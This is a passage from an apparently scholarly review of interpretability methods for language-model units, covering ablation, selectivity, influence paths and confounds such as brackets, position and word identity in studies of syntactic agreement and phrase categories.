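A low overlap or a large regression weight doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In Shibata and colleagues' LSTM, a cell-state unit can influence the rest of the network through the output vector, if its output gate opens, and through the weights from the cell state to the gates and updates at the next word. Suppose a unit is 1 inside every verb phrase and 0 everywhere else, but its output gate stays shut and those weights are close to zero. Its overlap is 0, but the network would make the same predictions without it. Training wouldn't necessarily remove such a unit, since it does no harm.

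A unit can also matter without separating any categories by itself. In the Vinken example, unit B had an overlap of 0.83, but subtracting its value from unit A's gave the verb-phrase depth exactly. If B were fixed at 0, the difference would be 1 for "Pierre" and "Vinken", as if the sentence began inside a verb phrase.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. Probes and histograms measure only what the neuron encodes. To measure what the model uses, a researcher has to change the unit and see what happens to the predictions.

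### Removing one unit at a time

The usual change is ablation, which means removing a unit or fixing its value. For grammatical number, it works like this:

1. Choose a prediction that depends on the property and has a right and a wrong answer. After "The boys near the car", for example, "greet" is right and "greets" is wrong.
2. Run the intact network on many such sentences and record how often it gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one.
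3. Fix one unit at zero and leave the rest of the network as it is.
4. Run the same sentences again and record the new accuracy.
5. Restore the unit and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.
6. Look for units whose removal causes a much larger drop than the others.

Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy. The researcher doesn't retrain the network after removing a unit, so the network can't learn to compensate for the missing unit.

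Besides accuracy, a test can measure the change in the probability that the model assigns to the correct output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) calculates how much the log-probability of the correct answer changes when a word or a vector dimension is erased. A negative result means that the model does better without it. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) uses ordinary Wikipedia text and measures the change in the probability of the actual next word. It removes units in groups of nine or ten and compares the effect with that of removing an equal number of random units from the same layer, because removing any ten units might do damage.

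### One unit for singular and one for plural

The best-known use of this method on an LSTM is in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues. They studied an existing network with two layers of 650 units, trained on plain Wikipedia text. They wrote templates for seven sentence structures and filled them with different words to produce 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. Then they removed each of the 1,300 units in turn.

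Two units stood out, both in the second layer. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for some of the structures. A dash means a drop of less than 10.

| Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
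| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 lowered it only when the subject was singular. The drop was largest when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. In these difficult cases, they were the only units whose removal consistently brought accuracy down to about the level of guessing. On a separate set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent. Removing unit 988 had no comparable effect there, so a researcher with only that test set would have missed it.

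The units' gates explain how they work. Of the two factors in an LSTM's update, the first is the input gate, which sets how much new information enters, and the second carries the information. For the singular unit and a sentence such as "The boy near the cars greets", the steps are as follows:

- At "boy", the forget gate clears the old value, the input gate opens, and the unit takes a negative value.
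- At "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0. The unit keeps its value, and the plural "cars" doesn't overwrite it.
- Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the last layer, which scores the possible next words.

(In the real network, the input gate is still slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this could help with compound nouns, where the number comes with the second noun.)

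The weights from this unit to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative value in the unit raises their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit is at −1.2, the output gate is at 0.9, and the weights are −2 for "greets" and 2 for "greet". The unit's output is then 0.9 × tanh(−1.2), or −0.75, which adds 1.5 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.5 from the score of "greet". Softmax turns that difference of 3 into odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of "greets". Fixing the unit at zero removes this contribution, so the choice between the verb forms depends on the other units. The plural unit works the same way for plural subjects.

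The ablation results, gate behaviour and output weights all support the same account of these two units, which makes the case for it much stronger than a histogram could.

### Units that separate singular from plural but hardly matter alone

For short sentences such as "The boys greet", removing any single unit did no noticeable damage. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units also held the number, so they left out the two long-range units and trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random plural example gets a higher value than a random singular one. The AUC was high for several words after the subject, but fell to about zero near the second noun when that noun had the opposite number. An AUC near zero means that the ranking was reversed, because these units now held the second noun's number.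 If the information had simply been gone, the AUC would have been 0.5.

The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Each separates singular from plural with an AUC above 0.9 while the network reads a noun, so their histograms would presumably overlap very little. Yet removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten units, of which 1,000 were tested.

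These ten units are the clearest example in an LSTM that a unit can separate a property without being needed for it. They also show a limit of ablating one unit at a time, which would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that none of the ten contributed to agreement.

### A unit that controls the other two

The number units need a signal for when to keep their values. To find units that might supply it, Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences and labelled each word with its depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Words later in a sentence also tend to be deeper, so they chose a sample in which depth was unrelated to position. A regression on all the units then explained about 85 per cent of the variation in depth.

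A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. Because such weights can mislead, the researchers also removed these "syntax units" as a group. This impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than removing most random groups of the same size did, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052 across five tests.

One of them, unit 1150, has a clear pattern. Its value rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply right after, even when another verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units are also unusual. The weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and the weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it.

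Such weights can open or close a gate almost completely. A gate whose total input is 0 is half open; adding 4 opens it to 0.98, and subtracting 4 closes it to 0.02. A high value of unit 1150 therefore pushes the forget gates of units 776 and 988 towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so these units keep their stored values and new nouns barely change them. The researchers did not report the effect of removing unit 1150 by itself, so the evidence for its individual role comes from its activity and weights and is less direct than the evidence for the two number units.

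A circuit this small should fail when it has to track two long-range dependencies at once. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, use the sentence "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". The long-range units can hold the grammatical number of "dog" for "ran", and the short-range units can hold the number of "mouse" for "bit", but no unit is free to hold the number of "cat" for "chased". As predicted, networks trained on artificial languages with this kind of nesting made the most errors on the middle verb. However, this prediction isn't unique to the small-circuit account, because an older theory of human reading also predicts the most difficulty there.

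### Grammatical gender in French

A result from one trained network could be an accident of training. For *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs of the same size on French Wikipedia, starting from different random weights. They then tested the networks on grammatical gender. After "la robe" (the dress), for example, the adjective should be "bleue", not "bleu", and the participle "tombée", not "tombé". They put up to 11 words between the noun and the word that had to agree with it, and in some sentences they added a second noun of the other gender.

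In every network, a few units turned out to be critical. The paper's summary gives one to five per network, while its table of units lists one to three. In some constructions with an interfering noun, removing one of these units lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent. The network that the paper describes in most detail had three important units:

- Unit 1098 affected gender agreement for both singular and plural nouns.
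- Unit 870 affected gender agreement for plural nouns.
- Unit 958 mattered when the sentence was long or had an interfering noun.

A few other units, such as 777, 917 and 987, also caused unusually large drops in some constructions, so the number of critical units depends on which sentences the test includes.

Unit 958 matters even though its activity does not visibly separate masculine from feminine. On a two-dimensional map of the units' activity, units 1098 and 870 formed clear clusters by gender. Unit 958's clusters were much less clear, and the paper groups it with a randomly chosen unit in this respect. A search for units with a low overlap between masculine and feminine would probably have missed it. It seems to track sentence structure, like unit 1150 in the English network.

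Removing the gender units damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues think the masculine is a default built into the network's weights, while the feminine needs an active signal from the noun. They add that the masculine may be stored redundantly or spread across many units.

A default to the masculine could explain the asymmetry on its own. A network that had lost all information about gender and always chose the masculine would get every masculine sentence right and every feminine sentence wrong. High accuracy on masculine sentences after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the remaining units still encode gender.

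*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports similar evidence from tests of Italian gender agreement in 20 networks, each with 1,300 units. When a noun of the other gender intervened, removing the three most important units of each network reduced average accuracy to 56 per cent for masculine subjects and 52 per cent for feminine ones, close to chance.

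### Following agreement through the gates

Ablation finds the units that matter but doesn't show the route by which information reaches them. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, traced that route in the same English network. They measured agreement as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

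$$q = s(\text{correct verb}) - s(\text{wrong verb})$$

To isolate grammatical number, they averaged the embeddings of the subject's singular and plural forms and treated the result as neutral. They then moved the subject's embedding gradually from this neutral point to its actual value and measured how strongly $q$ responded.

The chain rule from calculus divides this response among all the routes through the network. The contribution of one route is the product of the slopes along it, and the total is the sum over routes:

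$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{routes}} \;\prod_{\text{steps}} (\text{slope of the step})$$

If one route has slopes of 2 and 3 and another has slopes of 1 and 0.5, they contribute 6 and 0.5 (the products of their slopes), so the first route accounts for about 92 per cent of the response.

A simple sentence has 16 such routes through the gates and vectors of the network. A sentence with a prepositional phrase, such as "near the car", has 6,946, and adding an adverb raises the count to 41,561. The same route consistently carried the most positive influence. Along this route, the subject's number enters the first layer's cell state through the second factor of the update, passes through that layer's output vector, and enters the second layer's cell state in the same way, where it stays until the verb is due. The route's share of the positive influence was 47 per cent for simple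 sentences with a singular subject, but only 3 to 10 per cent for the longer ones. That is still a large share for one route among thousands, although other routes evidently carry most of the influence.

Lu and colleagues then divided the part of the path that runs through the second layer's cell state among its 650 units. Two units contributed far more than the rest, and they were the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found by a quite different method, ablation. However, the results differ on what the units do. By the path measure, both units matter for singular and plural subjects alike, and they matter even in simple sentences, where removing them had no visible effect.

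The researchers also tested the main route by fixing parts of the network at their average values. The table gives the share of correct verbs.

| Parts that work normally | With a prepositional phrase | With an adverb as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Everything except the route from the subject | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Only the route from the subject | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Everything except the route from the intervening noun | 0.93 | 0.99 |

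Blocking the subject's route leaves the network close to guessing. Keeping only that route preserves roughly half of the network's advantage over guessing, so the route is necessary but not enough for normal performance. The intervening noun often leads the network to choose the wrong verb form. Blocking that noun's route improves performance over the intact network, so part of a network can affect the output while making performance worse.

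### Selective units in image classifiers

None of these studies compared selectivity with importance across all the units in a network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did so for networks that classify images. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activity, $\mu_{max}$, and the average activity for all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and calculated

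$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with an average activity of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1.

They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In a larger network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes, gave similar results.

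This is the most direct evidence against treating low overlap as a sign of importance, but it comes from a different kind of network and category. An image classifier has to output the image class, whereas identifying a noun or a verb phrase is at most an intermediate step towards predicting the next word. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for intermediate features, and they say their findings may not apply to it.

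Later work also questions how much removing single units can show about selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another group confirmed the finding for single units, but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many units cumulatively. Redundant units could explain the difference. Whether a trained network uses selective units is also a separate question from whether it needed to develop them. To test the second, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity during training, as described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). The networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases learning them made performance worse.

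### Seven transformers and 67 grammatical tests

Ablation is now also used on much larger language models. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven open-weight transformers with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. For English, they used a benchmark of 67 syntactic phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical.

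To find the units for one phenomenon, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence. They compared the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its uncertainty, and selected the 1 per cent of units with the highest values. The method therefore finds a group of between about 675 and 1,310 units, depending on the model, rather than a single responsible unit. It selects units that respond to a grammatical violation, not units whose activation is high inside a category and low outside it.

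The selection was stable. When the researchers selected units separately from each half of the sentence pairs, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Random sets would share about 1 per cent.

They then used half of the pairs to select units, fixed those units at zero, and tested the model on the other half. Averaged over models and phenomena, accuracy fell by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91 points for Gemma and 12.72 for Mistral to 0.76 for DeepSeek.

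The gap between selected and random units also depended on how the researchers did the removal:

| Removal | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent of units, fixed at zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1 per cent, fixed at zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5 per cent, fixed at zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1 per cent, fixed at an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing 5 per cent of the units damages the model so badly that the choice of units hardly matters. Phenomena with more stable sets of units did not show significantly larger drops. As with the image classifiers, a consistent response was a poor predictor of the effect of removal.

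The study's main result concerns overlap, defined here as the percentage of selected units that two phenomena share. This is not the area shared by two histograms, so a high value does not indicate poor separation.

Tests of agreement between determiner and noun, as in "these cats", shared 69 per cent of their units on average, compared with 40 per cent for subject and verb and 23 per cent for pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Tests of different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with each other, and 6 to 8 per cent with tests of other phenomena. Russian and Chinese showed a similar tendency, although some kinds of agreement in those languages did not stand out.

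In a control experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which could make a sentence odd but kept it grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13 per cent with the agreement units, more than the units for other syntactic phenomena did. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, but the control suggests that these units also respond to unexpected words.

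### Redundancy can hide a unit's role

Defenders of histograms and probes can reply that ablation misses units with backups. Suppose two units each add 3 to the score of the correct verb, and the network needs only 2. Removing either one changes no answers, but removing both makes the network fail. The ten short-range units behave roughly like this. The two long-range units may also behave this way in simple sentences, where the path measure shows an influence and ablation shows none.

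Training can encourage such backups, because many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand this by copying the same information to several units. Researchers can test for backups by removing groups of units, but a network of 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs and over 160 million groups of three. In practice, they need a score such as selectivity or a regression weight to decide which groups to try, so ablation still depends on the observational methods.

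### A fixed value may not be neutral

The choice of replacement value is also a problem, because even zero may carry information. For the common-noun unit that resets to −1 after "(NN", zero may be a common value on other words, so fixing the unit at zero could falsely signal to the rest of the network that no noun is present.

Lu and colleagues make a related objection to the original ablation study. They think it may have wrongly treated zero as neutral for every gate, which could explain why each number unit seemed to matter for only one grammatical number. A gate fixed at zero blocks everything that passes through it, so they used average values in their own test.

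Replacing a unit's activation with its average can give it a value it never takes in normal use. For example, a unit that is 1 for 70 per cent of words and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.7. Morcos and colleagues found that using averages did more damage than using zeros in their image networks. In the seven transformers, the choice between the two made little difference for the selected units but a large difference for random units.

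A drop in accuracy after a unit is changed can come from the disturbance itself. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of emotion-related directions in language models, notes that its interventions show the output is sensitive to a direction, which doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it. The study also adjusts the size of each removal to match a random one, since a larger change could do more damage whatever it removed.

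A better replacement is often a value the unit takes in a comparable sentence, because this is much less likely to put the network in an unnatural state. For example, a researcher could record unit 776's value after "The boys near the car" and insert it after "The boy near the car". If the network then gave "greet" a higher probability than before, the unit would have passed on the information that the subject was plural.

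### Agreement is not a phrase category

The LSTM evidence is about number and gender, while the histogram scores are about nouns and phrases. Number suits ablation unusually well because it has two values, the network has to carry it across several words, and a single later word shows whether the network kept the information. No single word in plain text provides a similar test of whether the network has registered a verb phrase. A network could easily store number in one unit and spread verb phrases over fifty, so the results for units 776 and 988 don't show what the noun and verb-phrase units do.

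The syntax units are closer to phrase structure, but unit 1150 marks the stretch from a subject to its verb. In "The boy near the car greets the guy", that stretch ends just as the verb phrase begins. The unit might separate words inside the verb phrase from words outside it quite well, although its connections suggest that its role is to preserve the subject's number.

Neither Okamoto and colleagues nor Shibata and colleagues removed the units with the lowest overlaps, so it is unknown whether their networks use them. The bracketed networks would allow a fairly direct test, because the token "VP)" can be correct only when a verb phrase is open. One could fix the best verb-phrase unit at a value typical of words outside verb phrases and measure how far the probability of "VP)" falls where that token is correct. If it fell no further than after the same change to a random unit, either the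 network doesn't use the unit or other units hold the same information. Changing the units that the regression selected, first one by one and then together, would help distinguish these possibilities.

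## Whether a low overlap shows a syntactic category or something that accompanies it

A low overlap shows that a unit's values differ between words with a label and words without it, but not why. The lowest overlap in either LSTM paper, 0.03 for common nouns (NN) in the Tag network of Okamoto and colleagues, is also the easiest to explain without assuming that the unit represents nouns as a category.

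### The bracket announces the noun

In the Tag format, "the board" becomes six tokens: `(NP (DT DT) (NN NN) NP)`. The network is inside a noun whenever "(NN" is open. Since "NN)" always comes straight after "(NN", this happens only just after the network reads "(NN", so the labels "inside a noun" and "the last token was (NN" are equivalent.

Here is an invented unit that starts at 1.

| Token read | Inside a noun? | Forget gate | Update | Cell state |
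|---|---|---|---|---|
| (NP | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (DT | no | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DT) | no | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (NN | yes | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| NN) | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NP) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At "(NN", the forget gate closes and the update is −1, so the unit goes to −1 whatever its previous value. The gate and the update both depend on the current token's embedding, so large weights from the embedding of "(NN" are enough to produce the reset. The overlap for these six tokens is 0. A program that compared each token with the string "(NN" would also get an overlap of 0 without classifying any words, because the annotators had already classified them and the researchers had put the labels into the input.

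Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of adjacent tokens contain everything the network needs for nouns. The result is good evidence that an LSTM can devote part of one unit's range to one token, but it provides little evidence about nouns.

### When the text contains words

Adding words makes the noun test harder only if the brackets around single words are removed. With those brackets, the text reads `(NN board NN)`, and a noun lasts for two tokens. The unit has to stay at −1 for one more step, but it can still do this without any information about "board". Without them, the text reads `(NP the board NP)`, and the unit has to respond to "board", "director" and thousands of other nouns, each with its own embedding.

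Okamoto and colleagues dropped these brackets, but gave no noun overlap for that network. Shibata and colleagues give 0.06 for nouns in Tag+W, but don't say whether they dropped the brackets. If they did, 0.06 is much more impressive than 0.03 on tags alone; otherwise it is nearly the same result. Even without the brackets, a little of the annotation remains in the text, because both teams replaced rare words with their part-of-speech tags, so a rare noun appears as the token "NN".

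Verb phrases (VP) are a better test in either case, because they last for many words and nest. In the shortened Vinken sentence, the subject ends with "NP)", and the verb phrase that follows is `(VP will (VP join (NP the board NP) VP) VP)`. The last token often doesn't determine the label:

| Token just read | VP depth | Inside a VP? |
|---|---|---|
| First "NP)" | 0 | no |
| Second "NP)" | 2 | yes |
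| First "VP)" | 1 | yes |
| Second "VP)" | 0 | no |

A unit that responds only to the current token must respond the same way to both cases of "NP)". A simple switch, turned on by "(VP" and off by "VP)", classifies both correctly but is wrong after the first "VP)", when the outer phrase is still open. A low overlap for verb phrases therefore requires memory and something like a count, so the overlaps of 0.12 and 0.28 are more informative than the noun figures, although they are higher.

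The results still come from text that marks where every phrase starts and ends. Shibata and colleagues argue that the syntactic supervision is "only hinted", because the input doesn't specify that "VP)" closes "(VP", although the 2018 abstract describes the same kind of input as syntactic information that is "explicitly given". Their argument is a reasonable defence of the verb-phrase results, since the network did have to learn which brackets match. It doesn't defend the noun results, because a unit can reset at "(NN" without any link to "NN)". The bracketed task also isn't equivalent to the plain one, because "(VP" marks the start of a verb phrase that a network reading only "will" has to infer.

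The obvious check is to calculate the overlaps in a network trained without brackets in its input. Shibata and colleagues trained such a network but report overlaps only for networks with brackets. No one has yet published an overlap figure for a network that had to learn to identify nouns or verb phrases without brackets. Calculating one would require no new training, only the saved cell states and the treebank labels.

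A low overlap would not by itself show whether a unit follows a syntactic category or the particular words, positions or neighbours that go together with that category in plain text. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) points out that nested structure in natural language also often goes together with simpler statistics of word order, which makes it hard to tell whether a network has learned the rule or the statistics.

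### Particular words

Some units respond to particular words rather than to syntactic categories. In the transformer studied in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, neuron 1168 separates the token "and" from many others. Suppose, hypothetically, that "and" makes up 80 per cent of the coordinating conjunctions in a corpus, and that a unit's activation is high for "and" and low for everything else. Its overlap for the whole category would be 0.2, even though it responds to "or" and "but" as it does to words outside the category.

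Categories with few members are especially prone to this problem. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of translation models, found that fewer than 10 neurons were enough to recognise categories such as end-of-sentence markers and wh-adverbs ("when", "where", "why" and "how"). The models may store these categories compactly, or it may just take few neurons to recognise a few words.

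One control is to choose the best unit using half of the nouns and half of the other words, then calculate its overlap on the held-out words. A unit that responds to only a handful of words will have a high overlap on the held-out set. Even if a unit's overlap stays low, it may still depend entirely on the current word, because the network could have learned an embedding for every noun that pushes the unit in the same direction.

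A stricter control uses one word in two roles. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) does this for meanings, comparing a neuron's activations on sentences where "bank" is a financial institution and sentences where it is the side of a river. The score is the difference between the two averages, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

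The study calls a neuron sense-selective if its score is above 2, and sense-blind if its score is below 0.5 and it is active enough. The study also looks for "form detectors", neurons that respond reliably to one word whatever its sense.

For syntax, "plan" could replace "bank", since it can be a noun or a verb. A unit with an average of −1 on the noun, an average of 0.6 on the verb and a pooled standard deviation of 0.5 would score 3.2. A unit that responded to the word in the same way in both uses would score close to 0. The overlap between the histograms for the noun "plan" and the verb "plan" can also serve as the score.

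### Position in the sentence

English sentences usually start with the subject, so words inside a verb phrase tend to come later than words outside one. A unit that tracks the number of words read could therefore look like a verb-phrase unit, and Qian and colleagues found such units in the cell state.

Suppose a corpus contains only words at the third and twelfth positions, in equal numbers. At the third position, 10 per cent of words are inside a verb phrase, and at the twelfth, 90 per cent are. A unit whose value is the position divided by ten has the value 0.3 for 10 per cent of inside words and 90 per cent of outside words, and 1.2 for the rest. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which looks like good separation. But among words at the same position, the inside and outside histograms are identical, so the overlap is 1.

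Position units seem to be common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that are active only in certain ranges of positions, whatever the text is about, including some that never activate after the first few tokens. In translation models, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that many of the highest-ranked neurons capture position. It used a measure that would suit LSTM units as well, the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once its position is known:

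$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance within each position}}{\text{total variance}}$$

The unit in the two-position corpus would score 1, because its value never varies at a given position. The same formula works for word identity if values are grouped by word instead of by position. Neurons that encode position ranked at the top under different methods from neurons that encode the current word, so the choice of method partly determined which kind the researchers found.

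The way to control for position is to compare words at matched positions. Lakretz and colleagues did this for syntactic depth in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled words evenly across every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences. A similar sample with equal numbers of words inside and outside verb phrases at each position would rule out position as an explanation for a low verb-phrase overlap.

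### A few very frequent words

The overlap counts every occurrence of a word, so a few very common words can dominate a histogram. Suppose a unit's value is −1 on every noun. Suppose also that 20 very common words, such as "the" and "of", make up half of all non-noun occurrences, and that the unit's value is 0 on all of them. Thousands of rarer words make up the other half, and the unit's value is −1 on half of these occurrences. Then the value is −1 on a quarter of all non-noun occurrences, and the overlap is 0.25. If each distinct word counted once, the overlap would be close to 0.5, because the 20 common words would hardly matter.

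Shibata and colleagues met this problem in their component analysis and dealt with it by averaging the vectors for each distinct word, which noticeably reduced the variation along the main components of the update vectors. The same method would work for the overlap, with one average value per word in each histogram. But it would merge the noun "plan" with the verb, and so remove the cases that best distinguish a category from a list of words. Keeping every occurrence and weighting it by one divided by the word's frequency would be better, because each word would count equally and its different uses would stay separate.

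### Memory for recent words

A unit might also hold traces of the last few words. A noun is likely to follow "the", and "will" almost certainly means that a verb phrase has begun, so a unit with even a short memory could have a fairly low overlap.

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* measures how long units keep information, in the same LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied. The researchers ran the network on 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with ", and" in the middle, and then on versions in which text from elsewhere in the novel replaced the first part. The second part stayed the same, so any difference in a unit's value there had to come from the earlier words. This difference shrank as the network processed more words, and a unit's timescale is roughly the number of words it took to halve. If the difference was 0.8 at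 the start of the shared part and 0.4 three words later, the timescale would be about three words.

The researchers could measure timescales for 635 of the 650 units in the second layer. About 70 per cent of these units had timescales of less than three words, and about 13 per cent had timescales of more than seven. The two number units had timescales of about three words, and the syntax unit had one of about seven. The timescales were similar on Wikipedia text (a correlation of 0.82). When the cut fell at a full stop, most timescales were close to zero, which suggests that most units discard earlier information at the end of a sentence.

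Most of these units could still mark verb phrases despite their short timescales, even though many verb phrases are longer than three words. The researchers cut the sentences at ", and", where a new clause usually starts, and the verb phrase in that clause begins and ends at the same words whatever came earlier. A perfect verb-phrase unit would therefore soon have the same value in all versions of the sentence, and its measured timescale would be close to zero. The number units may have short timescales for a similar reason, because the new clause has its own subject. Ablation shows that they can carry number across four words, as in "The boys near the car kindly greet".

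The researchers also cut sentences at the fifteenth word. The timescales were again similar overall, but a few units were notable exceptions. Those units would be good candidates for phrase units, because this cut sometimes falls inside a phrase.

In another variation, the researchers shuffled the words before the cut instead of replacing them. Most units kept about the same timescale, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these units depend more on which words came earlier than on how those words were structured. This interpretation is uncertain because the timescale measures how fast a difference fades, not how large it was. Several units, nearly all with long timescales, had longer timescales when the researchers replaced the context with another coherent passage than when they shuffled it. The researchers suggest studying these units in future work on syntax.

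A timescale is therefore a useful clue, but properly controlling for recent memory requires keeping the last few words the same and changing only whether a phrase is open.

### What comes next

A language model predicts the next token, so a unit that seems to mark a category may instead carry a prediction. These two explanations can't be separated for nouns in the Tag network, because "NN)" always follows "(NN". A signal for "this is a noun" would have the same values as a signal for "predict NN) next".

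Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a character-level LSTM with 256 units on English Wikipedia and found what they call the word unit. Its activation often peaks at the ends of words, but it also peaks at "it" inside "its" and at "according" inside "accordingly". These peaks inside words suggest that the unit tracks something that usually accompanies the end of a word, rather than the end itself. It could be recognising the end of a familiar string or predicting a space.

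Two observations favour the first explanation. The unit doesn't peak at a closing bracket, although a space usually follows one. Across the whole training text, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability the model gave to a space was only 0.08. This is strong evidence that the activation doesn't rise and fall with that probability, but weaker evidence against a more complicated relationship, since correlation can miss patterns that show up in a histogram, as it does for the noun unit.

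Another of their experiments fits the same explanation. They trained a second network to find the boundaries between the parts of a word from the first network's internal values. It did much better at boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing" (F1 score 68.9), than at those where it couldn't, as in "dis+like" (27.6). The first network's knowledge of word parts therefore seems to come largely from its knowledge of whole words, so a unit that appears to mark word parts may be responding to something simpler.

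The same check would be easy to run on a verb-phrase unit. In a bracketed network, one would compare the unit's value with the probability of "VP)". In a plain-text network, one would compare it with the total probability of all verbs, because a sentence that has not yet reached its verb phrase usually has a verb to come.

### Random labels as a control

Each of these controls requires a specific rival explanation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general control for probes. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept it at every occurrence, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb and "board" as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A high score on the random task therefore suggests that the score on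 the real task may also reflect memorisation.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Values the probe reads | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
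| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word embeddings | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer predict real tags equally well, but the neural network predicts meaningless tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags shows little about ELMo. The last two rows are also a reason for caution in unit studies, because an LSTM with random weights supports almost the same accuracy as the trained second layer. The words themselves reveal most of the tags. Only the trained layer's larger difference in the last column suggests that it contributes something beyond word identity.

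A single unit needs a slightly different version:

1. Choose random words until together they make up the same share of running text as the common nouns.
2. Treat these words as a category and calculate the overlap for every unit.
3. Record the lowest overlap.
4. Repeat this with many random categories.
5. Compare the results with the lowest overlap for real nouns.

Taking the lowest overlap each time also gives the random categories the same chance to benefit from a search through many units.

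In the Tag network, the noun category consists of a single token, "(NN", so the random categories should also be single tokens, such as "(DT" or "NP)". If, for most of these tokens, the network has a unit with an overlap of about 0.03, then the noun result is not unusual. Okamoto and colleagues could have checked this with their existing data.

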